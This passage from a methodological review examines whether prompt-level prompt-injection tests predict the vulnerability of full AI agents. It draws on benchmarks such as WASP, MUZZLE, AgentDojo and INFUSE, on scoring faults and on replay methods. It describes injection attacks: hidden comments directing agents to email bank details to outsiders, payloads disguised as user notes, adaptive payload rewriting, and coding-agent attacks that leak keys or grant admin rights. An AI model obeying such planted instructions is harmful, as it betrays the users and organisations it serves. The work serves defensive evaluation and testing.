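Read literally, it means attacks cause harm no more often than they hijack the model. This is consistent with the falls from 94 to 42 per cent and from 100 to 50 per cent in the tests by Liao and colleagues, and with the effect of Anthropic's safeguards. But stronger attacks and repeated attempts can break the bound. The fixed wording never worked on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 28 per cent of tasks. The success rate against Opus 4.6 was 17.8 per cent on one attempt without safeguards and 57.1 per cent by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

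Dividing the work among several agents can also break the bound, as it did for GPT-4o in the email experiments by Chang and colleagues. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* reports a similar effect on tasks where the user's request is harmless and the harm comes from the environment or the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 73.0 per cent of these tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7 per cent when it worked within a multi-agent system, where the overall purpose was not visible from any one subtask.

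A system can fail less often than the model it uses. Bazinska and colleagues' argument that models weak in one step will be weak over several suggests that the system is at least as vulnerable as the model, but this is wrong as a statement about rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all 50 high-risk tasks when placed at the page, but only half of them in full runs. Operator's checks reduced its failure rate further without changing the model. An agent with no way to send data out could have a very weak model and still never leak anything.

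They may instead have meant that a model that does worse than another in single steps also does worse in a full system. This reading would be the most useful to developers choosing a model, but the evidence for it is mixed. The three agents compared in placed and full runs kept the same order, though two of them were the same model with different supervision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places between attempts and completed attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5V-Turbo swapped places between clicks and completed attacks. The comparison is safest when the models are about equally good at finishing tasks, or when one is so much more resistant that a difference in ability couldn't change the order. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol clicked 5 per cent of pop-ups and GPT-4o clicked 83 per cent, and no plausible difference in completion would reverse that order.

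A weaker reading is that a model that obeys injected text is a liability in any system built around it, and only the barriers prevent harm. EchoLeak supports this, since the model's tendency to follow the email was harmless only while at least one essential barrier held. So does the rise from 50 to 83 per cent between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were about equally easy to hijack. On this reading, a high single-step score is a good reason to worry about a system, but it doesn't measure the system's risk. Bazinska and colleagues come close to accepting this when they call for further work on how attacks spread beyond a single step and interact with the surrounding software.

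## Can the full-system test be trusted as the yardstick?

When a prompt-level score and a full run disagree, the full run may be the one that is wrong. It includes everything the prompt-level test leaves out, but it also depends on much more software. The tester's program has to plant the payload, supply the files and messages that the user's task requires, run the tools, and check whether the attack succeeded. Any of these steps can go wrong without an error message, and the program will still report a score.

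### Four faults in one benchmark

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) examines a benchmark for indirect prompt injection by checking its code against its data. Shaw does not name the benchmark, which had 43 attack scenarios and gave believable results. Shaw found four faults, built a corrected version, and ran the 43 attacks again on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

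The first fault kept payloads from reaching the agent. Each scenario described in free text where its payload belonged, and the program planted the payload only if that description matched one of four phrases in the code. If the code expected "email body" and the scenario had "body of the email", for example, the program would plant nothing, give no warning, run the agent on the test environment's default content, and count the run as an attack. The program failed to plant 39 of the 43 payloads for this reason. The published results therefore described one stock payload repeated dozens of times instead of a varied set of attacks.

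The second fault was in the scoring. The scorer counted an attack as successful if the agent used one of the attacker's target tools for any purpose. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to open a checklist of suppliers and confirm that each one is in the company database. A hidden comment in the checklist tells the agent to look up the suppliers' bank details and email them to an outsider. An agent that ignores the comment still has to query the database to do what the user asked. If the database tool is among the attacker's target tools, the original scorer records a successful attack. The corrected scorer also checks the arguments of the tool call, so this attack counts only if the agent sends an email to the attacker's address.

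Shaw applied both rules to the same 258 recorded runs. The attack success rate was 21.7 per cent when runs were scored by tool name, but only 1.2 per cent when the scorer checked the arguments. The old rule misclassified 53 runs. Only three runs count as successes under the new rule, so the ratio between the two rates, about eighteen to one, could easily have been much higher or lower. The size of the error also depends on how often the user's task and the attack need the same tool, so the ratio can't be used to correct results from other benchmarks.

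The third fault arose because all the scenarios shared one small set of emails and files. If a user asks for a summary of a file that isn't in the set, the tool returns "file not found" and the agent can't finish. The program recorded such failures as legitimate requests that the agent's defence had wrongly blocked. Even agents with no defence had a high rate of wrongly blocked requests, which revealed the error. An earlier report had concluded from failures like these that Gemma 4 12B could not use tools, but on ten simple tasks in the corrected version, the model made valid tool calls every time. Missing files can also distort attack rates, since an agent that gives up early may never reach the payload.

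Finally, the program saved only overall percentages, not what the agent read or did in each run, so nobody could have found the other three faults from the published results.

One of those results was a 62.8 per cent success rate for attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. In the corrected version, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. The model was not simply too weak to follow them, since it opened the poisoned material in 41 of the 43 runs and completed the user's part of the task in 72 per cent. But the fall from 62.8 to 0 is harder to interpret than the 258 re-scored runs, because the payloads, the environment and the scorer all changed together. It also doesn't show that the model is safe. The attacks were fixed texts not adapted to the model, and Shaw warns that a cruder or better-tuned payload might work. Even for these texts, zero successes in 43 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about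 8 per cent.

### A test that runs and a test that measures

Shaw distinguishes a scenario that is valid in form, meaning that the program can load and run it, from one that is valid as a measurement. The program can run the budget email scenario once it has a mailbox, a request and a scoring rule. But the scenario measures vulnerability only if the planted email is in the mailbox, the budget request leads the agent to it, the agent can complete the request with the messages provided, and the scoring rule distinguishes mail to the outsider from ordinary mail. The corrected program checks conditions like these before it starts and does not run if one fails. It also saves every tool call with its arguments, so anyone can re-score the runs later without calling a model.

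These checks would have caught the missing payloads, but they can't make up for a small number of trials. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attack scenarios per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 60 to 35 per cent, and the benchmark has only 43. A full-system test of that size can't reliably rank two agents whose true rates differ by less than 25 percentage points, so it can't show whether a prompt-level test ranks them correctly.

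All of this comes from a single benchmark with five tools, and Shaw considers counting the same faults in other benchmarks the most valuable next step. Some evidence already suggests that scoring faults are more widespread. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports flawed success measures, bugs and weak attacks in AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and *InjecAgent*. Several of the attacker's tools in Agent Security Bench are harmless, but using them still counts as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added a filter on tool results, the measured attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 69 to 16 per cent. They attribute the remaining 16 per cent to harmless tools, which there was no reason to block.

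### Agents that look safe because they fail

The scoring fault made agents look more vulnerable than they were. Tests of web agents have often had the opposite problem.

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in posts and issue reports on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They combined 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or making an outsider its owner, with two easy user tasks per site and two fixed payload templates, which gave 84 tests. A judge model read each run and decided whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. A separate rule checked whether the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted. The two scores correspond roughly to hijack and completion.

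| Model | Attack diverted the agent | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |

(The agents used different software to read and control the pages, so the gap within each row is more informative than the order of the rows.)

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". These agents were poor at web tasks in general, solving between 2 and 21 per cent of ordinary tasks from the same two sites when there was no attack. This kind of protection disappears as agents improve, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

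Some attacks that diverted the agent may have failed because it never saw the attacker's instruction. One of the two templates hid the instruction in a link's address. This template diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81 per cent of tests but never succeeded, while the plain-text template diverted it in 26 per cent and succeeded in 7 per cent. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which worked from screenshots, may not have seen the whole address. If so, it clicked the link without reading the instruction. But the link template also diverted o1 more often than plain text did and succeeded less often, and o1 received the pages as text, so screenshots are probably not the whole explanation.

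The user's tasks in WASP caused another problem. One asks the agent to post a comment on an issue saying that the team is working on it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, where the payload is. An agent that skips the description will look as though it resisted the attack.

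The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so Nikolić and colleagues strengthened them in four ways. They required the agent to post one of two comments, depending on whether the issue's description mentioned a critical loss of data. They changed the issue's title, originally "A note from a gentleman thief", to match its contents. For nine of the 12 attacks, they used a new template that presented the payload as a note signed by the user. They also let an attacking model rewrite a failed payload for up to five rounds, using the target's reasoning as feedback, which produced new payloads for the other three attacks. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 then succeeded 17 per cent of the time, or 8 per cent when the prompt contained a warning, each with a margin of 8 percentage points. Nikolić and colleagues describe both rates as lower bounds, because better payloads could raise them. Because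 all four changes were made at once, the result doesn't show how much of the rise came from making the agent read the description.

Other benchmarks share WASP's weakness. Wang and colleagues surveyed prompt-injection threats and found that in existing benchmarks, the agent's next steps typically depend only on the user's request, not on anything it reads along the way. All five benchmarks they compared also relied on template attacks.

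An attack can also fail because it takes too much effort. WASP's user tasks take one or two steps, but some of its attacks require the agent to visit several pages and fill in forms. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) write in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that an agent may seem to resist an injection "only because following it is too much work". They selected and revised 42 of WASP's tasks so that the attacker's goal was on the same page, one step away or several steps away, and added a goal that requires only opening a link.

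Successful attacks were still rare. With no added defence, attacks on Qwen3.8-27B worked in at least one of three runs in 4.8 per cent of the tasks, and attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna worked in 7.1 per cent on a single run. But in these tasks the agent could do its job without reading the payload. Seip and colleagues also adapted 65 tasks from the benchmark of Liao and colleagues, in which the agent has to read the poisoned text to find out how to do what the user wants, and the payload presents the harmful action as a necessary first step. In the adapted tasks, the rates were 46.2 per cent for Qwen and 38.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. This fits the view that agents look safe when their task doesn't depend on the poisoned text, but it doesn't prove it, because the two sets of tasks also differ in their websites, harmful actions and wording.

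While adapting those tasks, they found faults that could have distorted the scores. Some models noticed that the web addresses pointed to the local machine and concluded that the site was a mock-up. One attack deleted a system folder, which made every later administrator command fail. A scoring rule that counts an attack as successful only if the agent also finishes the user's task could have recorded this one as a failure because it did so much damage.

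### Fixed attacks and adapted ones

WASP used the same two templates on every agent. This shows how an agent responds to fixed text, whereas a real attacker can rewrite the text based on how the agent responds, which is called an adaptive attack.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates this process for web agents, and its full-system attack includes a prompt-level test. The program first runs the agent on the user's task and records which parts of each page the agent reads. It puts a placeholder in a promising spot, such as a reply to a post, runs the agent again, and records the model's context when the placeholder first appears. For the prompt-level test, it tries each payload with a single model call in that recorded context. It runs the whole agent only with a payload that seems to work. If the full attack fails, the program works out whether the payload never reached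 the model or reached it without effect, and changes the place or the wording accordingly.

They compared the resulting payloads with WASP's fixed template on shared goals, with ten full runs per site.

| Site | WASP's template | MUZZLE's payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gitea (software projects) | 10% | 90% |
| Postmill (forum) | 0% | 90% |
| Classifieds (marketplace) | 50% | 80% |
| Combined | 20% | 86.7% |

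The comparison favours MUZZLE, because Syros and colleagues chose goals for which it had already found a complete attack. The 86.7 per cent therefore measures how reliably a known attack works again. In the original searches, with an agent running on GPT-4o, 43 of 55 runs diverted the agent and 18 ended in a complete attack. Syros and colleagues also caution that differences in sites and goals make a direct comparison with WASP difficult. Still, the gap between 26 successes in 30 runs and 6 in 30 is too large to attribute to chance.

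The location of the injected text mattered as well as its wording. In a smaller experiment, with five runs per combination and no second attempts, WASP's template never diverted the agent, even when it was placed where MUZZLE had chosen. MUZZLE's own payloads succeeded in two of five runs in that location, but they always failed in an issue's title because they exceeded the field's length limit. A tester who saw only the results for the title field might have concluded that the model had resisted these payloads, when the website had never accepted them.

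Fixed attacks also make defences look stronger than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite payloads for AgentDojo's simulated environment, giving it only each version's success rate. PIGuard, an injection-detection filter, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted ones succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but four of them let some adapted attacks through. The exception was Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make and doesn't need to recognise malicious text. A low attack success rate is much better evidence of safety when the attacks are adaptive.

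A low score on a fixed attack becomes less meaningful as the attack ages. *Agent-as-a-Proxy* (2026) notes that recent frontier agents largely resist AgentDojo's standard attack text. They may only have learned to recognise one well-known template.

A prompt-level test with the same template has the same weakness. A model that recognises the text will probably ignore it whether the context is written into a prompt or produced by a full run. The two scores may then agree closely because both are too low.

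### Comparing levels without comparing attacks

If the attacks differ, a gap between a prompt-level score and a full-system score may have nothing to do with the level of the test. Suppose a tester measures one agent in four ways, with these invented results:

| | Fixed payload | Adapted payload |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level test | 10% | 60% |
| Full-system test | 5% | 40% |

The prompt-level test seems to exaggerate the danger twelvefold if its result for the adapted payload (60) is compared with the full-system result for the fixed payload (5). It seems to understate the danger by a factor of four if its result for the fixed payload (10) is compared with the full-system result for the adapted one (40). When both tests use the same kind of payload, the prompt-level rate is 2 times the full-system rate for the fixed payload and 1.5 times for the adapted one.

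This mistake is easy to make with published benchmarks. The b3 attacks are the strongest few out of more than 194,000 that people wrote while getting a score after every attempt, and WASP's are two handwritten templates. A model may score badly on b3 and well on WASP only because the b3 attacks are better. In MUZZLE's comparison, both kinds of attack went through full runs, and the rates still differed by more than a factor of four. Adapting the payload at both levels doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a payload tuned on a single model call may be too long for the field where it has to go.

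When the two tests disagree, then, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either is.

| | The prompt-level test is wrong | The full-system test is wrong | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level rate is higher | The payload is in the user's message | The program never planted the payload, or the task could be done without reading it | A search, filter or permission check stops the attack |
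| Full-system rate is higher | The payload is weak, or the context is implausible | The scorer counts ordinary tool use as an attack | A longer run gives the model more chances to comply |

Agreement between the two tests can mislead in the same way. If a prompt-level test of Llama 3.1 8B had given a rate of about 60 per cent, it would have nearly matched the faulty benchmark's 62.8 per cent, and a tester could have taken that as confirmation of both results.

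## How can one check that prompt-level scores predict full-system vulnerability?

A prompt-level score can support three predictions about a full agent. The first is that the model that does worse in the test will also do worse in the agent. The second is that the hijack rates will be similar, so a payload that hijacks the model in 40 per cent of prompts should hijack the agent in about 40 per cent of the runs in which it reaches the model. The third is that a defence that halves the score should also halve the harm.

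A tester needs many models to check whether prompt-level scores rank models correctly by vulnerability, but overstating the danger equally for all of them doesn't change the ranking. Checking whether the scores predict how often attacks succeed takes only a few models, but many cases matched across the prompt-level and full-system tests. To check whether they predict a defence's effect, the tester has to run both tests with and without the defence. An error that inflates the scores equally in both conditions cancels out of that comparison.

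A prompt-level test can rank models correctly without predicting how much their vulnerability will differ in a full system. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) measured attacks on two web agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 26.9 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by only 0.9 in BrowserUse. Gemini was more vulnerable in both agents, so a test of the models alone could have ranked them correctly. But that test would give only one estimate of the difference between the models, which could not match the results in both agents.

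### What researchers have compared so far

No published study appears to have tested the same models with matched attacks, both at the prompt level and in a complete agent, and reported how well the two rankings agree. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that testers concentrate on flaws in models and overlook flaws in the surrounding systems, but it offers no measurements.

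*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It tested up to 22 models on each of four agent-safety benchmarks, including AgentDojo and the prompt-level test *InjecAgent*. The three benchmarks that covered the most models ranked the same 18 models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found even less agreement. The four rankings scored 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and four random rankings would average 0.25. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on AgentDojo.

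These results are a good reason not to substitute one safety score for another, but they are weak evidence about prompt-level tests in particular, because the benchmarks also measure different kinds of failure. In R-Judge, one of Wang's four, a model judges recorded runs. AgentHarm, another of the four, tests whether an agent complies with harmful requests. The benchmarks' rankings might differ even if they all used full agents.

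High agreement can be equally uninformative. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results and found a correlation of 0.969 between the models' attack success rates on general and specialised texts. Both tests put the payload straight into the prompt, so the correlation shows that such a test can be consistent across texts, but not that it predicts what happens in an agent.

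### Comparing the two tests on the same cases

Nobody has published the comparison, so a developer who wants to rely on a prompt-level test has to make it. The method below starts with full runs and removes one part of the system at a time.

1. Run the complete agent on each task without an attack, then again with the payload planted where an attacker could put it. Keep the model, settings, tools and starting files the same, and repeat both versions several times.
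2. For every attacked run, log delivery, hijack and completion separately. A unique code in the payload makes delivery easy to trace, as in *Kill-Chain Canaries*. Look for the same harmful actions in the clean runs.
3. When the payload first enters the context, save the exact request that the agent's software sends to the model.
4. Send the saved request to the model alone, several times, and count hijacks by the same rule as in the live run. Then do the same with the payload removed.
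5. Replace the saved request with the simplified prompt that the prompt-level test would use, keep the payload, and count again.
6. If the count changes, restore the recorded parts one at a time, such as the system prompt, the earlier messages or the other search results, until the difference disappears.

The third step is harder than it looks because a transcript of the run may not match what the model received. *Roller* (2026), which describes software for recording agent runs, notes that the agent's program may condense the history, cut old tool results, rewrite the system prompt or drop the model's earlier reasoning. The software therefore captures each request as the program sends it.

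The tester also has to save the settings that control the model's output, because a replay with the right text but the wrong stopping rule could still be misleading. In *IBBench-Light*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models follow an embedded instruction when the user asks them to and leave it alone otherwise. They ran Phi-4-mini twice on 144 pairs of prompts and changed only which tokens would end its reply. The number of pairs in which it got both prompts right rose from 0 to 62.

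*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against injection, includes a careful version of the replay step. It restores the agent's state just after new tool content enters the context and before the next action. It then holds the history, tools and sampling settings constant, varies the user's message or the tool content, and compares the tool calls the model proposes, including all their arguments.

The live run and the replay need the same definition of a hijack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) scores only the response that follows the injected tool result. The model gets 0.4 points for calling the attacker's tool and up to 0.6 for matching the arguments, and an attack counts as successful only if the total exceeds 0.99. This rule is reasonable for a replay if the tester also applies it to the corresponding response in the live run. Comparing the replay's score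 with the outcome of the whole live run would confuse being hijacked with completing the attacker's task. The rule also shouldn't combine separate questions. Dziemian and colleagues used one judge for the harmful action and another for the visible reply, including whether it concealed the attack, and found that models failed in different ways.

Replaying a single response leaves out whatever the agent does next. A tester can replay later steps too, but must then choose what history to show the model. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) replays 80 recorded web tasks and always shows the model the correct past actions, even if it would have acted differently. This makes clean and attacked steps easy to compare, but it prevents an early mistake caused by the payload from affecting later steps. For an attack that develops over several steps, the histories should therefore come from attacked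 runs.

A difference between two of these measurements usually points to a particular part of the system:

| Comparison | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions in clean and attacked runs | The attack caused the excess; if there is no gap, the scoring rule may be counting ordinary work |
| Planted payloads and delivered payloads | A search, a filter or the agent's own route kept the payload out |
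| Live response and replay of the saved request | The recording is incomplete, or the settings differ |
| Hijacks in the first response and hijacks in the whole run | The model complied later, so a test of one response is too low |
| Replay and simplified prompt | The simplification removed or added something that affects the model |
| Hijacks and completed attacks | The agent failed at the task, or something outside the model blocked it |

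### Clean and attacked runs in practice

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) carried out the first step on a large scale in *INFUSE*. Their benchmark, published in October, gives a coding agent 40 tasks in sealed containers, such as fixing a bug or writing documentation. Its 56 attacks include uploading a private key and making a service account an administrator. The payloads are placed in file contents, file names, configuration files, archives and terminal output. Eighteen models did every task once without an attack, and 19 models produced 26,220 runs with an attack and no defence.

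A judge model classified the agent as influenced by the attack in 19.6 per cent of attacked runs, averaged over the models tested. A second check, for concrete traces of the harm, gave 15.4 per cent. Under the judge model's classification, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9 per cent for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Runs without an attack help to interpret these rates. GPT-5 finished 92.5 per cent of its tasks without an attack and 94.3 per cent under attack, although 26.3 per cent of the attacks worked. It often treated the injected instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the user's work, so a user who looked only at the finished task would not have noticed the attack. A preview of Gemini 3 Flash finished 18.1 per cent of tasks under attack, but it finished only 32.5 per cent without one, so the attacks only partly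 explain its low completion rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low attack success rate because a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as robustness.

The comparison uses fairly few clean runs, though. Each is compared with about 36 attacked runs, and a single run isn't enough to estimate how often an agent finishes a task.

The judge's score roughly corresponds to hijack, and the trace check to completion. They disagreed on 10.8 per cent of runs. In about three quarters of those, only the judge flagged a compromise, often because the agent had begun to pursue the attacker's goal without producing the expected trace. In the rest, only the trace appeared. An attack can't be complete without a hijack, so these must be scoring errors or ordinary work that happened to match the check. For GPT-5.4, the traces appeared in 19.6 per cent of runs,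 while the judge flagged a compromise in only 12.6 per cent.

The judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human readers agreed that the agent had complied. The readers' sample of 219 runs was chosen to include many disputed ones, so the judge probably missed a smaller share overall. A majority vote of three judge models found about 95 per cent of the compromises that the readers had identified.

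INFUSE doesn't send the recorded contexts to the models without the agent's software, so it can't validate a prompt-level test, but it does show whether attacks still work when that software changes. The main runs used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets the model issue one shell command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had worked there, with the same model and task, in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 of 456 (22.4 per cent) worked again.

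| Agent software and model | Original attack success | Share of those attacks that worked again | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 53.0% | 35.7% | 18.9% |
| Claude Code, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 18.9% | 8.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 28.0% | 2.7% |
| Codex, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 21.2% | 9.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5-Nano | 11.6% | 9.3% | 1.1% |

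Nguyen and colleagues conclude that rankings need not persist across agents, because the share of attacks that worked again doesn't rise steadily with the original success rate. That is true, but their data don't show a ranking that changed. The last column estimates the share of attacks that worked in both programs, and within each program it puts the models in their original order. It also leaves out attacks that would work only in the new program, since nobody tried those. The experiment is much better evidence that success rates don't carry over.

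The size of the drop is uncertain, partly because the selected attacks had all worked once and some would have failed on a second try even in the same program. GPT-4o-mini finished the user's task in only 20.5 per cent of the repeated runs in Claude Code and 13.6 per cent in Codex, so some attacks may have failed because the model couldn't use the tools properly.

The effect of defences depended just as much on the setting, so a test of one defence on one model in one agent would have missed most of the variation. On tasks chosen because attacks often worked, telling the agent to follow only the user's bracketed request cut average attack success from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. Paraphrasing everything the agent read cut the average by 16.3 points but slightly raised the rate for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Progent, a permission system that held up against adapted attacks in AgentDojo, produced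 no measurable benefit when Nguyen and colleagues adapted its rules to shell commands.

### How many runs are enough?

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester plants a payload in 250 runs of an email assistant. The payload reaches the model in 200 of them, hijacks the model in 80 and leads to harm in 60. For simplicity, every hijack happens in the model's first response after it receives the payload.

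| Stage | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 200 of 250 | 80% | 75 to 84% |
| Hijack, given delivery | 80 of 200 | 40% | 33 to 47% |
| Completion, given hijack | 60 of 80 | 75% | 65 to 83% |
| Harm | 60 of 250 | 24% | 19 to 30% |

The three rates multiply to 24 per cent. Multiplying the lower ends of their intervals together, and then the upper ends, gives a range of 16 to 33 per cent. That range is too wide because it treats all three estimates as wrong in the same direction at once. When all the stages come from the same runs, the tester can calculate the interval directly from the 60 harmful runs out of 250.

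For each of the 200 cases in which the payload arrived, the tester then sends the model the saved request once and the simplified prompt once, and compares both results with the live run.

| Test | Hijacked in both | Live run only | Test only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved request, replayed | 69 | 11 | 13 | 107 |
| Simplified prompt | 70 | 10 | 26 | 94 |

The replay produced 82 hijacks and the live runs produced 80, but 24 individual cases had different outcomes. Since the inputs were identical, the model's random sampling alone can cause that much disagreement. This disagreement is the baseline for judging the simplified prompt.

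The simplified prompt gives 96 hijacks, a rate of 48 per cent compared with 40 per cent for the full system. The evidence for a real difference comes from the 36 cases where the two tests disagreed, of which 26 were hijacked only with the simplified prompt and 10 only in the full system. If the two tests were equally likely to produce a hijack, a split this uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 2 to 14 percentage points. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of 200 as unrelated would get an interval from −2 to 18, and might conclude that the tests agreed.

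Whether 8 points matters depends on the use. A tester who decided beforehand to accept an error of up to 15 points could use the simplified prompt. One who could accept only 10 would need more cases, because the interval extends past 10. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two tests agree, since a very small experiment will almost never detect one.

Average scores on two tests also don't show how few cases may pass both. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the model Qwen3-4B answered correctly on 132 of the 144 requests to follow an embedded instruction and 109 of the 144 to ignore it. It got both versions of the same record right in only 97 cases.

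Treating related records as independent can make a confidence interval too narrow. The 144 records from Zhou and colleagues were variations on 12 basic tasks. If all 144 were independent, the 95 per cent interval around the 97 successes would be 59 to 74 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead, it was 53 to 82 per cent. The intervals in the invented example are also too narrow if the 250 runs come from only a few tasks or payloads.

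If the assistant resists a payload in all 60 runs, the true hijack rate could still be almost 5 per cent. At a rate of 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no hijacks would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, which is just low enough to rule out that rate at the 95 per cent confidence level. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after *n* runs without a hijack is 3/*n*, so getting it down to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs.

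Testing a defence takes even more data. Suppose a defence halves the hijacks in the simplified prompt and cuts harmful runs of the full system from 60 to 40 out of 250. The estimated reduction in the full system is one third, but if the two sets of runs are independent, the interval extends from about 4 to 53 per cent. That range includes 50 per cent, so the tester can't tell whether the prompt-level test exaggerated the benefit.

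Checking whether two tests rank models in the same order takes many models, because rankings of only a few will often agree by chance. Five models can appear in 120 different orders, and 8 of those have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with any given order, so one random ranking in fifteen would look like strong support. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that with ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be chance. Wang found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02.

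### Models, channels and tasks the test has not seen

A tester can check whether prompt-level scores predict full-system vulnerability by fixing the prompt, the payloads and the scoring rule, writing down the predicted results, and then running the full agent on new cases. New cases are needed because adjusting a prompt until its score matches a set of full runs shows only that the prompt fits those runs.

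The held-back cases should include models that played no part in choosing the payloads or the wording. They should also include other channels, since a model can resist a payload in one channel and follow it in another, as DeepSeek Chat did. New tasks are just as important, because average attack success in INFUSE ranged from 4.6 per cent on an image-processing task to 51.6 per cent on one that involved technical writing. A developer who wants to use the test for more than one agent has to hold back an agent as well.

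It helps to report these groups separately, because a test may predict the result for new tasks in a familiar channel but fail to predict it when the channel changes, and an average over both would hide that.

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on agents that control smart homes, using matched scenarios in a simulator and on physical devices. The simulator passed all 240 trials with a light, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. They then built a risk profile from measured trials and finalized it before the evaluation. It predicted failures on a control path that they had never measured physically, and it did better than a simple baseline in all 11 held-out sessions. They studied reliability rather than attacks, but the result shows that a simpler test can be trusted to some extent outside the cases used to build it, and that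 a simulated full run may itself need to be checked.

### What older fields found

Researchers who study malware detectors faced a similar choice. These detectors turn a file into a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests. Altering the list is much easier than building working malware with the altered features, and many studies only altered the list.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, tested two detectors of Android malware, one a hardened version of the other. The hardened detector had looked safer because an attacker had to change more features to evade it. They built working apps by transplanting code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Against both detectors, every app their software could modify without crashing evaded detection. The extra changes took the attacker little effort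 because one piece of transplanted code could add many features. Counting changed features had therefore overstated how much the hardening helped, at least against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, turned this kind of check into a procedure. They trained one detector against altered feature lists and another against working malicious PDF files, then attacked both with working files. If the first detector held up about as well as the second, altered feature lists were a good substitute for working files. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files that the attacker failed to get past each detector.

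| Detector | No special training | Trained on altered features | Trained on working malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical version | 2% | 100% | 96% |

The feature-space attack was a poor substitute for real attacks on the two detectors that examine a file's structure, but a good one for attacks on the detector that examines its content. Tong and colleagues improved it by forbidding changes to features that the malware needs in order to work. With that restriction, SL2013 stopped 87 per cent of the attacks and Hidost stopped all of them.

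Training on working malware did not always protect detectors better. Against a different attack, MalGAN, most of the detectors trained that way failed every time, while those trained with the simpler, restricted attack stopped every attempt. MalGAN changed only feature lists, though Tong and colleagues considered its changes easy to build into real files. A realistic test with a single attack can be a worse guide than a simpler test that covers more possibilities.

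The largest gap between component and full-system results comes from a study of self-driving cars. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied printed patterns that stop a car's object detector from recognising a stop sign. When tested on the detector alone, the five attacks they reproduced hid the sign in 5 to 71 per cent of video frames. In a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking, none made the car run the sign.

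The attacks worked well at long range, where missing a sign does no harm yet, but poorly at the distance where the car had to decide to brake. The average over all frames had hidden this difference. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, the system still detected the sign in 90 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and the tracking software retained it from one frame to the next.

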